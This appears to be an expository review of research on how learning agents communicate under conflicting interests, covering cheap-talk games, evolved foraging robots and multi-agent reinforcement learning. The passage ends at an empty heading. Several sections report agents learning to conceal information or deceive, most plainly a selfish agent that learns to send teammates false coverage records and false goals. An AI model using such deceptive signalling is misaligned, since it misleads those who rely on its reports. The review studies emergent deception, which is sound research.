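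Both agents were small neural networks with two hidden layers, and each learned only from its own loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven values of b, from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. For each value, they tried 100 random combinations of training settings, such as learning rates and network sizes, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They reported the best combination, so the main results show what such agents can learn under favourable settings, which may be much more than they typically learn.

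The lowest combined loss rose steadily with the bias b. Part of that rise was unavoidable, because the two losses can never add up to less than b. But for moderate biases the agents clearly did better than they would have without communication, and they needed no special learning rule or bonus. At 120° information transfer became erratic and negligible, and at 180° the agents settled into uninformative behaviour after some early instability.

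Noukhovitch and colleagues regard these results as confirming Crawford and Sobel's theory. The results match the theory's general pattern, with less information communicated at larger biases and none beyond some point, but they cannot match it more closely because a circle has no ends. In a stable interval code, each interval would have to differ in length from its neighbour by 4b in the same direction all the way round, which is impossible because the last interval is next to the first. No interval code with one fixed response to each symbol is therefore stable on the circle, even at a small bias. The agents communicated anyway, though Noukhovitch and colleagues mention in a footnote that the agents generally never settled on one policy. They kept changing their behaviour while their losses stayed low.

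The type of message also affected the result. In a second version, the sender transmitted a real number drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance its network had learned to set. The combined losses were lower than with symbols, which suggested better communication, but at biases of 120° and 150° the listener was exploiting the sender. The listener came close to its own target, while the sender's loss was usually close to b, well above the 90° it could have had by sending noise.

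The sum of the sender's and listener's losses doesn't show how evenly those losses are split, because every point on the shorter arc between the two targets gives the same sum. When the targets are 120° apart (b = 120°), losses of 0° and 120° have the same sum as two losses of 60°. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore recommend choosing training settings by the sum of squared losses, which is 14,400 for the uneven split and 7,200 for the even one.

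The exploitation had little to do with the rewards. Most of it disappeared when Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender's network learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself, and the agents then divided the losses fairly evenly even at 120°. The sender had apparently been bad at learning how to add noise. The case that the rewards set a limit at 120° is also weaker, because agents communicated usefully there with a different kind of message and a better training method.

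### A negotiator with nothing to gain from talking

Cao and colleagues' negative result came from a bargaining game. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own private values for the three kinds, between 0 and 10 per item. They take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepts within the turn limit, which varies at random between four and ten, both get nothing.

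The agents could communicate through two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding if accepted, and the other carried cheap talk in strings of arbitrary symbols. Cao and colleagues ran the game with each channel alone, with both, and with neither, so in some conditions an agent had to decide whether to accept a proposal it could not see. They also compared selfish agents, each rewarded with its own share, with "prosocial" agents, each rewarded with the sum of the two shares. In the terms used above, w was either 0 for both agents or 1 for both.

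They measured success as a fraction of the highest joint reward available, averaged over 20 seeds:

| Agents' reward | Symbols only | Neither channel | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Sum of both shares | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents did no better with symbols than without them. Their messages mostly repeated one symbol, whatever the items were worth. Prosocial agents reached 0.99, and their messages carried information. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the messages. It was right 81 per cent of the time for the agent that moved second but only 26 per cent for the agent that moved first, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the rules did not assign those roles.

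Talking still helped only a little, because prosocial agents already reached 0.95 in silence. An agent that cares about the total reward can do well by taking everything it values. With both channels open, the prosocial agents did slightly worse than in silence, which Cao and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

In another of their experiments, they trained one agent against a community of ten, in which either one or five members were prosocial, and then tested it against the prosocial members. With the symbol channel, a selfish agent obtained between 97 and 100 per cent of the maximum possible reward. A selfish partner can easily exploit agents that count its reward as their own.

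Cao and colleagues took the selfish agents' failure to communicate as support for the view that language needs cooperation. They cited Crawford and Sobel for the claim that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. This misreads the theorem, which allows partial communication up to a bias of 0.25. Cao and colleagues also suspected that the agents would need repeated games, in which a partner could punish a broken promise.

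Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the game and found a different explanation. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything when neither channel was open. Adding the symbol channel changed nothing. Noukhovitch's team could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' original result for this condition, an unstable but roughly equal split, despite several weeks of work and the original researchers' help. When the agents could see each other's proposals, they divided the items much more evenly, so the first mover had a great deal to lose if its partner became better informed.

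To check whether the agents were unable to communicate or unwilling to, Noukhovitch and colleagues made communication very easy by replacing the symbols with a mask. Each agent only had to choose, for each kind of item, whether to reveal or hide that part of its proposal. The second mover tended to reveal its proposals. The first mover learned to hide everything because this preserved its advantage, and the rewards did not change.

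In another version of the game, agents could no longer accept a proposal with a special signal. The game ended when one agent repeated the proposal the other had just made. This was hard for both agents without a communication channel, so the first mover lost its advantage and both earned little. With a channel, selfish agents now learned to use the symbols, and both earned more on average than they had without one. Play was still somewhat unstable, and the agents missed much of the possible reward.

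Both versions used the same items and private values, so the agents' preferences conflicted equally in each. The new rule changed what each agent would get if nobody talked. A measure of conflict based only on preferences over outcomes, such as b, does not capture this change. This omission does not matter in Crawford and Sobel's game, because better information reduces both agents' losses equally. In bargaining, however, information can shift reward from one agent to the other, so an agent that does best when nobody talks has no reason to start talking.

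### Learners in Crawford and Sobel's own game

The circle and bargaining models can't be compared exactly with the original model. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, returned to the straight line and divided it into six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The sender had six signals and the listener had eleven possible responses. Each agent kept a table of estimated payoffs. The sender's table had an entry for each signal in each state, and the listener's had one for each response to each signal. After each round, the agent moved the relevant entry a tenth of the way towards the payoff it had just received. It usually chose the option with the highest estimate and tried others less and less often over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations for each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

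Every run settled, usually within a million rounds, and nearly all ended at or very close to an equilibrium. Signals carried less information as b increased. For most biases, the amount matched either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. The agents switched to the less informative code at somewhat smaller biases than theory required, where the sender's payoff was nearly the same under either code. The table of intervals above suggests why. As b approaches 0.25, the lower interval shrinks towards zero and a two-interval code becomes barely better than silence, so a learner that reacts to differences in payoff has little incentive to keep using it.

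Honesty is easier to sustain on the coarse grid than on a continuous line. With states 0.2 apart, a sender with b below 0.1 would rather tell the truth than claim the next state up, so exact reporting is an equilibrium. Pooling becomes the only equilibrium above b = 0.3, compared with 0.25 on the continuous line. Giving agents only a few discrete states to talk about removes the small exaggerations that prevent exact reporting in the continuous game.

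Condorelli and Furlan liken their learners to human subjects, who they say convey slightly less information than the most informative equilibrium allows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a study of language models, says that people in laboratory experiments frequently convey more than that equilibrium allows. The second description is probably more accurate, since both papers cite the same 2006 experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, whose title begins with "Overcommunication".

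### More information than any equilibrium allows

By 2023, simple learners seemed to do about as well as equilibrium theory predicted and no better. Garrido-Merchán argues that no learner can do better. In his view, the bias sets "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", and an informative code that is not an equilibrium will not survive training. But in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (February 2026), Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen describe learners that do better than equilibrium theory predicts.

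Calvano and colleagues' sender is also a table-based learner, but their listener does not learn from rewards. It always has access to the sender's current code and gives the best response to it. They use this setup to represent services such as a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts, where an algorithm learns slowly and the people it advises quickly work out how to interpret its advice. The listener cannot distinguish deliberate signals from the sender's random experiments, which become very rare in the long run but never stop entirely.

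Calvano and colleagues prove that, with b = 0, any code the sender settles on must deliver at least a high share of the benefit of perfect information. With 21 states, this minimum is 98 per cent. In 1,000 simulations that started from pooling, the final share was between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent. Pooling breaks down because small accidents reinforce themselves. If the sender uses one signal slightly more often in a certain state, the listener's response to that signal moves towards that state. The sender then earns more by using the signal in that state, so it does so more often.

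The sender never reached full honesty in these simulations, even when it started there. A listener that knows some signals are exploratory hedges by responding to an extreme report with something nearer the middle. The sender learns to correct for this by reporting states as more extreme than they are, and neighbouring states at the two ends of the scale come to share signals. Exploration can therefore produce exaggeration even without a conflict of interest. If exploration fades very slowly, however, the sender nearly always becomes fully honest.

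With a bias, the sender does not settle on a code. Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of the game can be the end point of learning when b is greater than half the distance between adjacent states (0.025 with 21 states). The interval codes fail because they leave some signals unused. The sender still tries such a signal now and then, in any state, so the listener learns nothing about the state from it and responds with 0.5, its best guess without information. With b = 0.1, a sender that sees state 0.4 earns the most from that response, so it starts using the spare signal and the code begins to change.

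In Calvano and colleagues' simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the changes in how senders used signals formed a repeating cycle, which they call an "escalator". At the top of the scale, groups of states shared signals permanently. Below a certain cutoff, nearly every state had its own signal, but the signal for each state kept changing. Senders in one state learned to use the signal of a higher state to get a longer stay. Senders in that higher state were then taken for a lower one, so they too switched to the signal of a higher state. The signal that the lowest state had used fell out of use and came to mean nothing in particular, until senders near the middle adopted it.

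Throughout the cycle, both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. That standard is low at b = 0.2, since on a continuous line the best equilibrium separates only the lowest tenth of the states from the rest. It is still surprising that a sender that always tries to exaggerate conveys more information than a sender in equilibrium. Exaggeration destroys information only when different states get the same signal. If the sender shifts up one signal in all the lower states at once, a listener that knows the current code reads each signal one step lower and loses no information.

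The sender benefits too. When the listener interprets signals correctly, the sender's average loss equals the listener's plus b², so anything that keeps the listener better informed helps both. The sender cannot commit to a signalling strategy, but its slow learning partly substitutes for commitment, because by the time it has learned to exploit the listener's current interpretation, the listener has changed it.

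Noise is another possible explanation for the gain. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) had already proved that, at almost every bias, a channel that occasionally replaces the sender's signal with a random one can improve on Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. In their construction, senders in the lowest interval of states spread their signals over nearly the whole vocabulary, so almost every error looks like a low report. A listener that receives a low report allows for a possible error and responds a little higher than it otherwise would. Senders in low states want a higher response, so this gives them less reason to exaggerate.

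But that result concerns a stable code with constant noise in the channel, while Calvano and colleagues' sender gains from a code that keeps changing. In their biased simulations, the sender eventually did worse the more slowly exploration faded, the opposite of what they found at b = 0. A designer who doesn't know whether the sender's and listener's interests conflict therefore can't tell whether slower fading will lead to full honesty or leave the sender worse off.

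These findings conflict with Condorelli and Furlan's less directly than they appear to. Condorelli and Furlan's agents stopped exploring completely, so an unused signal could stay unused for ever and a code could stop changing. Their listener also had to learn from its own payoffs at the same rate as the sender, and could not anticipate each change. Either difference might explain the stable outcomes, but nobody has yet varied them separately. Garrido-Merchán's ceiling applies only to agents that eventually stop adapting.

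The gain probably depends on how fast the listener learns. Calvano and colleagues show that their theoretical results still hold for a listener that learns, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. They leave open what happens when the listener is slower than the sender. They expect that the sender would overshoot by adjusting its signals to outdated responses, and that exaggeration might then escalate faster or the signals might stop carrying information.

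## Foraging robots selected as individuals or as groups

In both Crawford and Sobel's game and Noukhovitch and colleagues' circle, a number, b, sets the conflict of interest directly. Foraging simulations usually have no such number, and the conflict depends on how much room there is at the food and on whose success the modeller counts when choosing the parents of the next generation. The modeller's choice sets w, the weight of other agents' payoffs in an agent's objective. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied this choice in simulated robots that could switch on a light at no cost.

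### An arena with room for eight

Ten robots start at random positions in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite corner. Both give off the same red light, which is visible everywhere, so the robots cannot tell them apart from a distance. The food is on a disc of grey paper and the poison on a disc of black paper, and a robot's floor sensors detect the colour only once the robot has driven onto the disc. For every twentieth of a second, a robot gains one point if it is on the food disc and loses one if it is on the poison disc. Each colony has ten one-minute trials.

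Each robot has a camera that covers all directions and a ring that can glow blue. The light uses no energy and doesn't reduce the robot's score. A small neural network with 30 inherited connection weights sets the speed of the robot's two tracks and switches the light on or off. These weights are random at the start, so the first robots don't search for food, and their lights carry no message.

A robot that lights up at the food could help the others find it. But only eight of the ten robots fit around the food at once, and robots sometimes push each other away from it. Emitting light has no cost, so this crowding is the only cost of an honest signal. In the inequality for lying, the extra cost of a false signal (Δc) and the lying penalty (L) are both zero.

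Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations and repeated each treatment 20 times, starting from new random weights. They compared the results with control populations whose blue lights were disabled. The simulator modelled the physics of a real robot, and the evolved controllers behaved the same way when loaded onto real robots.

### Whose success counts

The researchers bred the next generation in four ways. They chose as parents either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, regardless of colony, or every robot in the best 20 colonies, including poor performers. They then filled each new colony with either ten copies of one genome or ten unrelated robots.

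| Colony members | Parents of the next generation | Weight on others (w) | Foraging compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | All robots in the best 20 colonies | 1 | Better |
| Clones | The best 200 robots | About 1 | Better |
| Unrelated | All robots in the best 20 colonies | 1 in effect | Better |
| Unrelated | The best 200 robots | 0 | Worse |

The weights in the table follow from the breeding rules. Clones in a colony share a genome, so that genome does no worse when one clone loses food to another. Under colony selection, every member of a winning colony becomes a parent, so even an unrelated robot benefits as much from a colony mate's point as from its own. Only an unrelated robot under individual selection gains nothing from its colony mates' success.

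The inequality also applies to a robot that stays dark at the food. Let g be what the robot gains if the others stay away, and h what the others lose by not finding the food. While there are free places at the food, a newcomer gains much more than the feeding robots lose, so h is much larger than g. Staying dark is then worthwhile at w = 0 but not at w = 1.

Biologists call this comparison Hamilton's rule. A helpful act spreads if rb − c > 0, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Here g is the sender's cost of lighting up at the food and h is the benefit to the others, so the sender should light up if rh > g. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with other foraging robots and found that altruism depended on relatedness, cost and benefit. *Evolutionary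 robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes one version in which unrelated robots pushed small tokens to a nest alone, while related robots gave up some of their own fitness to push large tokens together.

### Food signals and poison signals

Without lights, robots in all four treatments learned to find the food and stay there. Clones under colony selection did best, and unrelated robots under colony selection did worst. The researchers attribute the differences to how efficiently selection worked in each treatment. In a mixed colony, a poor forager becomes a parent if its nine colony mates are good enough, so colony selection is slow to remove bad genomes. Researchers who train groups of robots call the difficulty of working out how much each member contributed the credit assignment problem. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning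 in swarms of robots*, point out that an exact answer requires considering every subset of the group, or 1,024 subsets for ten robots. A team reward can therefore make agents worse at their task even when it removes the incentive to deceive.

The lights improved foraging in three of the four treatments, by between 7.1 and 16.7 per cent. The figures come from *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* by Sara Mitri (2009), who worked on these experiments for a doctorate.

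Clones under colony selection developed two codes. In 12 of the 20 replicates the robots lit up mainly near the food, and in all 12 they approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Floreano and colleagues measured the response by placing each robot half a metre from a stationary robot with its light on and checking whether it moved closer or further away.

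Both codes were honest, but the food code worked better. Colonies that used it scored 259.6 on average, compared with 197.0 for colonies that signalled poison. A robot can keep signalling food for as long as it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when feeding robots block the red light. A robot can warn about poison only after driving onto it.

Under colony selection, populations of clones that signalled poison never switched to the better code, signalling food, in the last 200 generations. A mutant that lit up at the food would have driven away colony mates that had evolved to avoid blue light. The Lewis game also has two codes that a population cannot easily leave, but there both codes score the same. Here, shared interests made the signals honest, but the populations that signalled poison still scored about a quarter less than those that signalled food.

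Populations abandoned a signalling strategy more easily when it was weakly established. Poison-signalling clones under colony selection lit up 82.3 per cent of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18.3 per cent for clones under individual selection and 24.0 per cent for unrelated robots under colony selection. During the last 200 generations, three replicates of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection switched from signalling poison to signalling food.

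### Lights that led away from the food

Unrelated robots under individual selection could benefit from keeping others away from the food. In all 20 replicates, they tended to light up when they were far from it. In 17 of the 20, other robots still approached the lights, although one would expect them to learn to ignore or avoid them. According to Mitri's figures, colonies of these unrelated robots scored 4.7 per cent lower than colonies with disabled lights.

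Floreano and colleagues called this a deceptive strategy and suggested how it might have evolved. The first robots switched their lights on and off at random. Once robots had evolved to gather at the food, even random lights made that area the brightest, so robots that approached blue light found food sooner. After this response had spread, robots could exploit it by lighting up elsewhere, which reduced the crowd at the food. In support, the researchers reported that robots forced to use their lights at random evolved an attraction to blue light. Where robots controlled their own lights, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

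### From a cue to a suppressed signal

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process generation by generation. They used the same arena and studied only unrelated robots under individual selection, again with 20 replicates. In a control experiment, every robot's light came on at random half the time, so selection could change how robots moved and responded but not how they signalled.

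To measure the information in the light, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked these by how much blue light the robot saw in each. They then counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, until the robot reached the food. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, the information index is

I = (H_max − H)/H_max, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and H_max = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

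The index I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if its position relative to the light is completely predictable. For example, I is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time.

In the control experiment, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere from the third generation on, and robots were significantly attracted to it after the ninth. The lights were a cue because they carried information that no robot had evolved to send.

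When the lights could evolve, the early generations looked much the same. The information index rose to 0.12 at generation 16, then fell steeply until generation 46. Robots had begun to keep their lights off, especially near the food, and after generation 52 they were much less likely to light up there than near the poison. Selection now shaped the light according to its effect on other robots, which made it a signal rather than a cue, but selection was also making it less informative.

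The information in the lights never fell to zero. Robots were still slightly attracted to blue light at generation 500, and Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between senders and listeners. When listeners respond strongly, a robot that lights up at the food soon has a crowd around it, so selection favours robots that stay dark. As the lights become less informative, listeners respond less (q falls in the inequality), and lighting up at the food does the sender less harm. Eventually selection is too weak to remove all the mutants that still light up.

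The evidence for this feedback is mixed. Attraction to blue light fell between generations 36 and 200, after the information had started to fall. But the correlation between how strongly robots responded to light and how strongly selection favoured darkness near the food averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 replicates. Mitri and colleagues also cut the rates of mutation and genetic recombination a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent, a smaller drop than expected if new mutations were the main reason for the remaining light. The information did not fall, because the robots also became better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

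Weak selection left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. Their responses to blue light also varied. About a third avoided it, and a little over a third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average robot.

### Deception or concealment

In 2007 the researchers described these robots as deceptive, but in 2009 they said that robots evolved in almost the same way suppressed information. Mitri's thesis says that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. National Geographic covered the 2009 experiment in an article titled *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, although its text describes the robots as becoming secretive.

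The information index cannot show whether the signals were honest or deceptive because, like mutual information, it would also be at its maximum if the lights always led robots directly away from the food. Honesty here depends on whether following the light took robots towards the food or away from it.

Attraction to blue light probably still took the robots towards the food, even though each robot was less likely to light up there. The robots in the last generations lit up 13 per cent of the time near the food. If they did so 40 per cent of the time elsewhere and spent half their time on the food disc, which covers 2.4 per cent of the arena, blue light would still be about 13 times as concentrated on the disc as in the rest of the arena. This would explain why the attraction survived for hundreds of generations, and Mitri found that the highest-scoring robots were slightly attracted to blue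 light.

A light away from the food could still deceive a particular listener. To meet the functional definition, it would have to draw the listener away from food and benefit the robot that lit up. That benefit is doubtful, because a decoy mainly helps the robots already feeding, and the robot that produces it is somewhere else. A robot that stays dark at the food protects its own place, so individual selection should favour darkness at the food more strongly than decoys elsewhere. This fits the results of Mitri and colleagues, who describe a general decrease in light emission that was greatest near the food. If decoys had been the main strategy, robots should have lit up more often away from food as they evolved.

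The strongest evidence for deception is that the lights lowered average performance by 4.7 per cent, since robots that only hid information should have done about as well as robots with no lights. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots that were most strongly attracted to blue light or most strongly repelled by it. They scored 0.01 on average, while the best group of robots scored 0.29. But replacing 2.3 per cent of a population with robots that score almost nothing lowers the average by only about 2.2 per cent, less than half of the loss. Either milder responses to light also did some harm, or the lights made the evolution of good foraging less efficient.

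Information suppression describes the population as a whole better than deception does. Some individual lights may still have been deceptive. To test this, one could switch off single lights away from the food and see whether the robots that had produced them scored lower.

### Between strangers and clones

The 2007 experiment compared only the two extremes of relatedness. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested levels between them, and Mitri's thesis describes an earlier version of the work in detail. The colonies had eight robots, the food source was smaller, and selection always acted on individuals. The researchers created intermediate relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions. A colony of seven clones and one different robot has a relatedness of 0.75, because two robots picked at random have a 75 per cent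 chance of being clones of each other. Other mixtures gave 0.25 and 0.54.

Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose (rank correlation 0.59), and performance also improved (0.76). Robots in more closely related colonies lit up more often near the food and less often elsewhere. Mitri also evolved robots that could not see blue light. Their performance did not correlate significantly with relatedness, so relatedness seems to have helped the other robots mainly by improving communication.

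For a single decision with fixed g and h, the inequality predicts a sudden change from concealment to honesty once w exceeds g/h. The robots changed gradually, probably partly because g and h vary from moment to moment. When only two robots are at the food, a third takes almost nothing from them, so even a small w makes it worthwhile to light up. When the places are full, a newcomer can feed only by displacing another robot, and g is nearly as large as h. A population with an intermediate w would then do best to signal only in some of these situations, although a controller this simple could only approximate such a rule.

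Performance stopped rising at a relatedness of 0.75, where it was about the same as among clones. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even the slightest misalignment between individual and collective interests can make a group perform worse. That can happen, but in this experiment one stranger among seven clones did no measurable harm.

The experiment also showed that how often robots signal is a poor guide to how reliable their signals are. The total amount of light did not differ significantly between levels of relatedness, but colonies that lit up more did better when the robots were clones (a correlation of 0.89) and worse when they were unrelated (−0.44). This is a problem for field studies, because biologists often use how often animals signal as a stand-in for reliability, which is hard to measure.

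Living populations can respond to relatedness in the same direction. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a selection experiment on bacteria that use a chemical signal to coordinate their behaviour. Where relatedness was lower, a gene involved in making the signal was less active, and the bacteria produced less of a secreted enzyme.

Earlier simulations had suggested that kinship keeps signals honest, but they had not isolated its effect. Mitri's thesis discusses two from the 1990s, one by David Ackley and Michael Littman and the other by Michael Oliphant, in which offspring lived close to their parents. Communication evolved even though senders had no direct reason to inform anyone, and the researchers credited kinship. Ezequiel Di Paolo replied that other features of the spatial arrangement might have been responsible. Agents that live among relatives may also compete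 mainly with them, which can cancel the benefit of helping them. Floreano and colleagues avoided this problem because their robots competed to reproduce across the whole population, and relatives shared a colony only because the researchers had put them there.

### Where the first signal comes from

In every treatment the robots began with lights that flickered at random, and this starting point matters. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) instead models agents that start with no behaviour that could develop into a signal. The agents live on a square grid with scattered food, and each has a light. Four inherited numbers control how often an agent uses its light, how much the light depends on whether food is present, how often the agent moves, and how far it moves towards lights.

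When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations each, although it would have helped the agents. A signal requires two of the numbers, a tendency to use the light and a link between the light and food. A response requires the other two, movement and attraction to light. A mutation changes only one of the four, so an agent that starts to use its light, for instance, gains nothing if the others cannot respond.

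Communication could emerge if agents already either signalled or responded to signals. Blythe and Scott-Phillips started some runs with agents that lit up on food but did not move, and others with agents that moved towards lights but never lit up. Communication was more likely to emerge in the runs that began with lights, because an agent that begins to move finds more food even if it does not respond to the lights, while an agent that begins to light up gains nothing until others respond. When the researchers removed the independent advantage of moving, this difference disappeared.

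The robots' random lights became informative as soon as robots gathered at the food, and a response to the lights evolved afterwards. Biologists call this route to signalling ritualisation. A standard example is scent-marking, which began with animals urinating as they left their territory. In the other route, called sensory manipulation, the response comes first and senders evolve to trigger it. In the 2007 explanation of the robots' behaviour, ritualisation came first and manipulation of the resulting response came later.

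Blythe and Scott-Phillips removed any incentive to deceive by making each light visible only to agents with identical inherited numbers. Even so, communication was less likely to emerge from an existing response when lights could mutate to come on where there was no food. False signals in a young population can therefore arise by accident and are not enough to show a conflict of interest.

### Swarms that no one breeds

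Filling every colony with clones could make robots honest, but Cazenille and colleagues explain why this may not be possible for robots that must keep learning after their release. Evolving a swarm of clones requires a central computer to test one controller at a time and copy it to every robot. A swarm learning by itself has no such computer, and its robots improve by sending their controller settings to their neighbours, often with an estimate of their own performance.

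Each robot must then judge its own success by a measure that the designer wrote in advance. If that measure rewards a robot for food it collects itself, controllers that collect food at others' expense will spread, and emergent signals will face the same pressure as any other behaviour. But copying also makes neighbours alike. Cazenille and colleagues cite work in which robots reduced their own chances of survival to help robots with whom they shared information. The weight w can therefore arise from who copies whom, even if the designer never included it in the reward.

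How plentiful the food is also affects whether sharing information is worthwhile. Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues (2026), in *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches*, simulated robots from two nests that could learn the location of food by exchanging messages. Social robots usually accepted a message, while aggressive ones often refused and drove the sender back to its nest. Social robots typically did better in the short term, which mattered most when food was scarce and could run out. When food was plentiful, being more social consistently helped only if there were no aggressive competitors. Because no robot could send a false location, the experiment tests the value of communication but not its honesty.

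### News that keeps a competitor away

In the robot arena, a light at the food helps competitors and harms the sender. But a sender can benefit from telling a competitor about food if the competitor would do better elsewhere. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) studied two foragers that start together at one end of a line of sites. The starting site gives a reward of 1 per step. The site at the other end gives more, but a forager learns of it only by getting there. Two foragers at the same site share its reward equally. Each forager has a fixed exploration rate, the probability that it takes a random step instead of heading for the best reward it has found.

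When the richer site is four steps away and yields a reward of 2.1, two foragers that each explore at a rate of 0.28 are in equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing its rate alone. Their combined lifetime reward is 9,357, with later rewards counting slightly less. They are also in equilibrium if one explores at a rate of 0.30 and the other stays at home, which raises their combined reward to 11,082. Both foragers do better in this second equilibrium, including the one that stays at home, but foragers that adjust their rates in small steps end up in the first from 83 per cent of starting points.

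Wolfe and Plotkin then added a signal that goes out automatically when a forager reaches the richer site. The other forager can respond by changing its exploration rate. In the only remaining equilibrium, both explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the richer site, and the other then stops exploring. The pair earns 11,362, about 21 per cent more than when both explored without a signal. Neither forager has a reason to be the one that stays at the poorer site until the other finds the richer one. The forager that receives the signal then does better by staying, because it can have the poorer site almost to itself.

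The signal did not always help. Wolfe and Plotkin considered many distances and rewards at which an equilibrium with two explorers was worse than another stable outcome. When the other outcome was better for both foragers, the signal removed the two-explorer equilibrium in 45 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how far into the future the foragers' rewards counted. When the other outcome raised the pair's total but left one forager worse off, the figure was 8 to 29 per cent. If both foragers stay at home, the signal cannot help because neither makes the discovery that would trigger it.

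All of these signals are true, because a forager in the model cannot signal before it reaches the richer site. The payoffs suggest that it would benefit from signalling earlier. Suppose one forager could announce a discovery at the start, and the other believed it and stayed at home. The liar could then explore alone at a rate of 0.30, and the pair would earn 11,082. The forager at home can earn at most 5,000, so the liar would get at least 6,082, compared with its half share of 5,681 when signals are honest. The liar would gain at least 401, and the listener would lose at least 681. To prefer honesty, a sender would have to give the listener's payoff a weight of at least 0.59.

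## What happens when listeners learn

Deception works only if the listener still responds to the signal. For example, a forager that announces a false discovery gains only if its competitor acts on the announcement. Repeated lies tend to lower q, the probability that listeners act on the signal, as long as listeners keep learning. If the modeller stops their learning, q stays the same however often the sender lies.

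### One selfish agent in a trained team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tried both in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents are neural networks that move around a grid and see only the cells near them. Each agent converts what it sees into a list of numbers and sends it to any agent within range. The other agents combine the messages, pass them on, and use the result to choose their next move.

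There were three tasks. In coverage, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40 per cent of them blocked, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In split coverage, only cells in the right-hand half earn a reward, and the agents have to reach them through a single gap. In path planning, 16 agents move around a small warehouse where no two can occupy the same cell, and each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal.

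At first every agent learned from the whole team's rewards (w = 1). Messages raised the average return in all three tasks, for example from 38.9 to 52.9 in split coverage. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one agent with a selfish one, which learned only from its own reward (w = 0) while the other agents' networks stayed frozen. They tested one selfish agent that could send messages and one that could not. Finally, they let the team learn again. The table gives average returns per agent.

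| Task | Agent | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team learns again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Teammates | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Split coverage | Teammates | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Teammates | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

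Sending messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128 per cent in coverage, 229 per cent in split coverage and 112 per cent in path planning, but lowered its teammates' returns. In the coverage task, the fully cooperative team had averaged 67.1. The teammates' average fell to 58.6 when the selfish agent was silent and to 45.6 when it sent messages.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, on cooperative agents only, to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages, so the network learned the code that the listeners used. Its reconstructions showed that cooperative agents sent truthful messages, while the selfish agent sent a false record of the cells it had covered or, in path planning, a false goal. The teammates did much better beside a selfish agent that sent no messages, so missing information cannot explain their losses.

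The damage to the group differed greatly between tasks. In split coverage, the six agents' returns total 265 with or without the messages, and in coverage they total 332 with them and 339 without, so the selfish agent mainly took cells that its teammates would have reached. In path planning, it gained 19.9 while its 15 teammates lost a total of 286.5, presumably because misled agents got in each other's way. By the inequality, the selfish agent would have done better to stay silent in path planning if it had given its teammates' returns a weight of only 0.07, compared with 0.90 in coverage and almost exactly 1 in split coverage. A little shared reward could therefore deter the most wasteful manipulation, though perhaps not milder versions.

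In a control experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok removed the competition by putting the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other, with messages still able to cross. The selfish agent learned to cover its own half, the team kept covering the other, and it made no difference whether the selfish agent could send messages. Its messages made a difference again when it was placed in the team's half. False messages therefore appeared only when the agents competed for the same cells. The selfish agent's objective left out the others' rewards but did not reward harming anyone. In the inequality, g was zero in the divided grid, so the agent had no reason to lie or to be truthful.

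### Two advantages for the deceiver

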